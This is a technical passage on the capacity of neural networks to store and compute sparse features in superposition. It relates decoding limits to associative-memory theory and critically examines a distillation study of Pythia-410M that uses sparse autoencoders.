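The decoder matters just as much. With 17,000 random directions, convex decoding would exactly recover typical inputs, including their strengths, from a hidden layer of the same width. The limits for convex decoding and full representation are nearly equal in the table only because of their constants at these sparsities. For much sparser data, the full-representation limit approaches about one and a half times the convex decoding limit.

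Choosing better directions makes less difference. Using a tight frame instead of random directions raises the Gaussian estimate for the active set from 1,700 to 2,600 at $p=0.01$, but only from 13,000 to 14,000 at $p=0.001$. Neither change is large enough to explain the gap between support recovery and full representation.

### The factor shared with associative memories

The factor $1/(p\ln(1/p))$ also appears in the capacity of sparse associative memories, for the same reason: the chance of a false activation can't be much larger than $p$. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds a cut-off $\theta$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, so the cut-off must satisfy $\theta^2\approx2\sigma^2\ln(1/p)$. Substituting the interference variance, $\sigma^2=pn\langle v^2\rangle/m$, gives

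$$\frac nm\approx\frac{\theta^2}{2\langle v^2\rangle}\cdot\frac1{p\ln(1/p)} .$$

Only the cut-off and the mean squared strength $\langle v^2\rangle$ differ between the models. In the memory, every active neuron has strength 1 and the cut-off can rise almost to 1, which gives the constant $1/2$. In the toy model, $\langle v^2\rangle=1/3$, and a higher cut-off allows more features but misses more weak activations. In the sparse limit the best compromise is $\theta\approx0.72$, which gives the constant 0.77. The crude balance would need a cut-off of 1.15, which is above the strength of any feature, so a thresholding readout cannot reach the 43,000 and 290,000 features that this balance gives.

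The match is even closer between convex decoding and Gardner's optimal memory. For non-negative features, the exact threshold for convex decoding can be written as

$$\frac mn=\min_v\Big\{p(1+v^2)+(1-p)\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)^2\big]\Big\},$$

where $u$ is a standard normal variable. At $m=n/2$ this gives $k/m=0.558$, the value that Donoho and Tanner calculated. Gardner's formula for the best weights has $\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)^2]$ in place of $1+v^2$, and for sparse patterns the difference is negligible. Both formulas give about 19 features or patterns per dimension at a sparsity of 0.01 and about 119 at 0.001. These are slightly more than the simpler formula for convex decoding gives. In both, the best $v$ grows as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$, so the tail of the normal distribution again supplies the logarithm.

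The factor $1/(p\ln(1/p))$ can also arise without a threshold. For small $p$, $H(p)$ is about $p\log_2(e/p)$, so the entropy bound grows almost as $1/(p\ln(1/p))$ too. In that bound, the logarithm comes from the information needed to specify which features are active. Finding this factor in another system's capacity therefore doesn't show that false activations set the limit.

### A test by distillation

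Earlier measurements on language models covered how overlaps and loss change with width, not how many features fit. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) applies a capacity formula directly to distillation, which trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. In their theory, a student of width $m$ can hold at most $m/(p\ln(1/p))$ of the teacher's features, which is the small-noise limit for full representation. The student keeps the most important features, and the total importance of the rest sets a lower bound on its loss.

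The experiments started with 48 configurations of the toy model, with 10, 20 or 40 features, teacher widths from 3 to 10 and firing probabilities from 0.2 down to 0.01. Predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93 across 140 data points. The formula tended to overestimate the floors, and it applies to much larger systems than these networks. At $p=0.01$, the formula allows 21 features in a single dimension, but a line has only two directions, so no decoder could tell which of 21 features of unknown strength was active.

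For a real teacher, they used Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. To estimate $n$ and $k$, they trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three of its layers. They took $n$ to be the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 100,000, and $k$ to be the average number active at once. In layer 12 this gave $n=28{,}665$ and $k=218$, so $p$ was about 0.0076 and the critical width was

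$$k\ln\frac nk\approx1{,}065 .$$

The other layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. They then distilled the teacher into students of five widths.

| Student width | Features dropped, by the formula | Predicted floor | Measured loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

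The predicted floor is in units of squared latent activation, so comparing it with the measured loss requires a fit. Sarkar and Deka found that the loss was close to 8.97 times the predicted floor plus 0.623, with $R^2=0.993$. But this line has two free parameters for five points, and both quantities fall steadily with width, so the fit doesn't establish that this capacity formula is better than another, such as one feature per dimension. Wider students also have far more parameters, from 18 million for the narrowest to 405 million for the widest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

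A bigger problem is the constant part of the loss, which Sarkar and Deka call an architectural baseline. The widest student has the same width and depth as its teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. Its loss of 0.586 probably comes mostly from limited training (30,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens). Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8 per cent.

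The estimates of $n$ and $k$ depend on the autoencoder. About 87 per cent of the latents in layer 12 counted as features, so the size chosen for the autoencoder largely determined $n$. Doubling $n$ at the same $k$ would raise the critical width only modestly, to about 1,220. But halving $k$ would lower it to about 610, and $k$ depends on the sparsity penalty used in training. The paper also gives two different values of $k$ for layer 8, about 7,400 in its account of training and 235 in its results. The larger value would put the critical width above 10,000.

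The formula isn't a strict limit either. It implies that Pythia-410M is too narrow to represent all the features an autoencoder found in it. It also predicts that the loss floor vanishes at the critical width, whereas in the theory of Guo and colleagues the loss there is still about half its value with no features represented. Sarkar and Deka take the formula from compressed sensing, which concerns particular decoders and mostly random directions. The evidence supports only that distillation loss falls with width and that importance estimates from an autoencoder can be rescaled to follow that fall.

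Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six broad concepts, such as French text and legal text. Even at width 128, the probes' accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the teacher's. They infer that the students lost many fine-grained features rather than whole concepts, but they did not check whether individual features disappeared in the predicted order.

### Computing with features takes more width

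A layer in a language model has to compute new features as well as store old ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that this can require far more width. Their tasks include reordering a list of features and computing many pairwise ANDs, each of which is active when two given input features are both active. For a network able to perform every task in such a family, computing $n$ output features takes at least on the order of $n\log n$ bits of parameters. If the network consists of a fixed number of $m$ by $m$ matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, then

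$$n\le O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\log m}\right).$$

The basic argument is that $n$ features can be reordered in $n!$ ways, and each reordering needs its own setting of the weights. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of 8-bit weights has 8 million bits, so if the encodings of inputs and outputs are fixed, it can implement every reordering of at most about 460,000 features. Adler and Shavit extend the result to networks that make some errors. The bound holds for any activation function, but it applies to whole families of tasks, and some individual tasks may be much easier.

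They also construct a network that computes pairwise ANDs without error, with width of order $\sqrt n\log n$ and a constant number of layers. They assume that only a constant number of input features are active at once. Under the same assumption, storing $n$ features can take width of only order $\log n$, so the gap in width between storing and computing is exponential.

At a fixed firing probability $p$, the gap between the storage and computation limits may not matter, because the storage limit grows in proportion to $m$ while the computation limit grows almost as fast as $m^2$. Ignoring constants, the storage limit $m/(p\ln(1/p))$ equals the computation limit $m^2/\ln m$ when $p=1/m$. Computation is therefore the tighter limit only if features fire less often than about once in $m$ inputs. For a width of 1,000, that means $p$ below about 0.001.

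Trained networks may not come close to these limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network that computes pairwise ANDs, and reports that the network falls well short of the theoretical bounds because the setup limits the number of neurons but allows many parameters.
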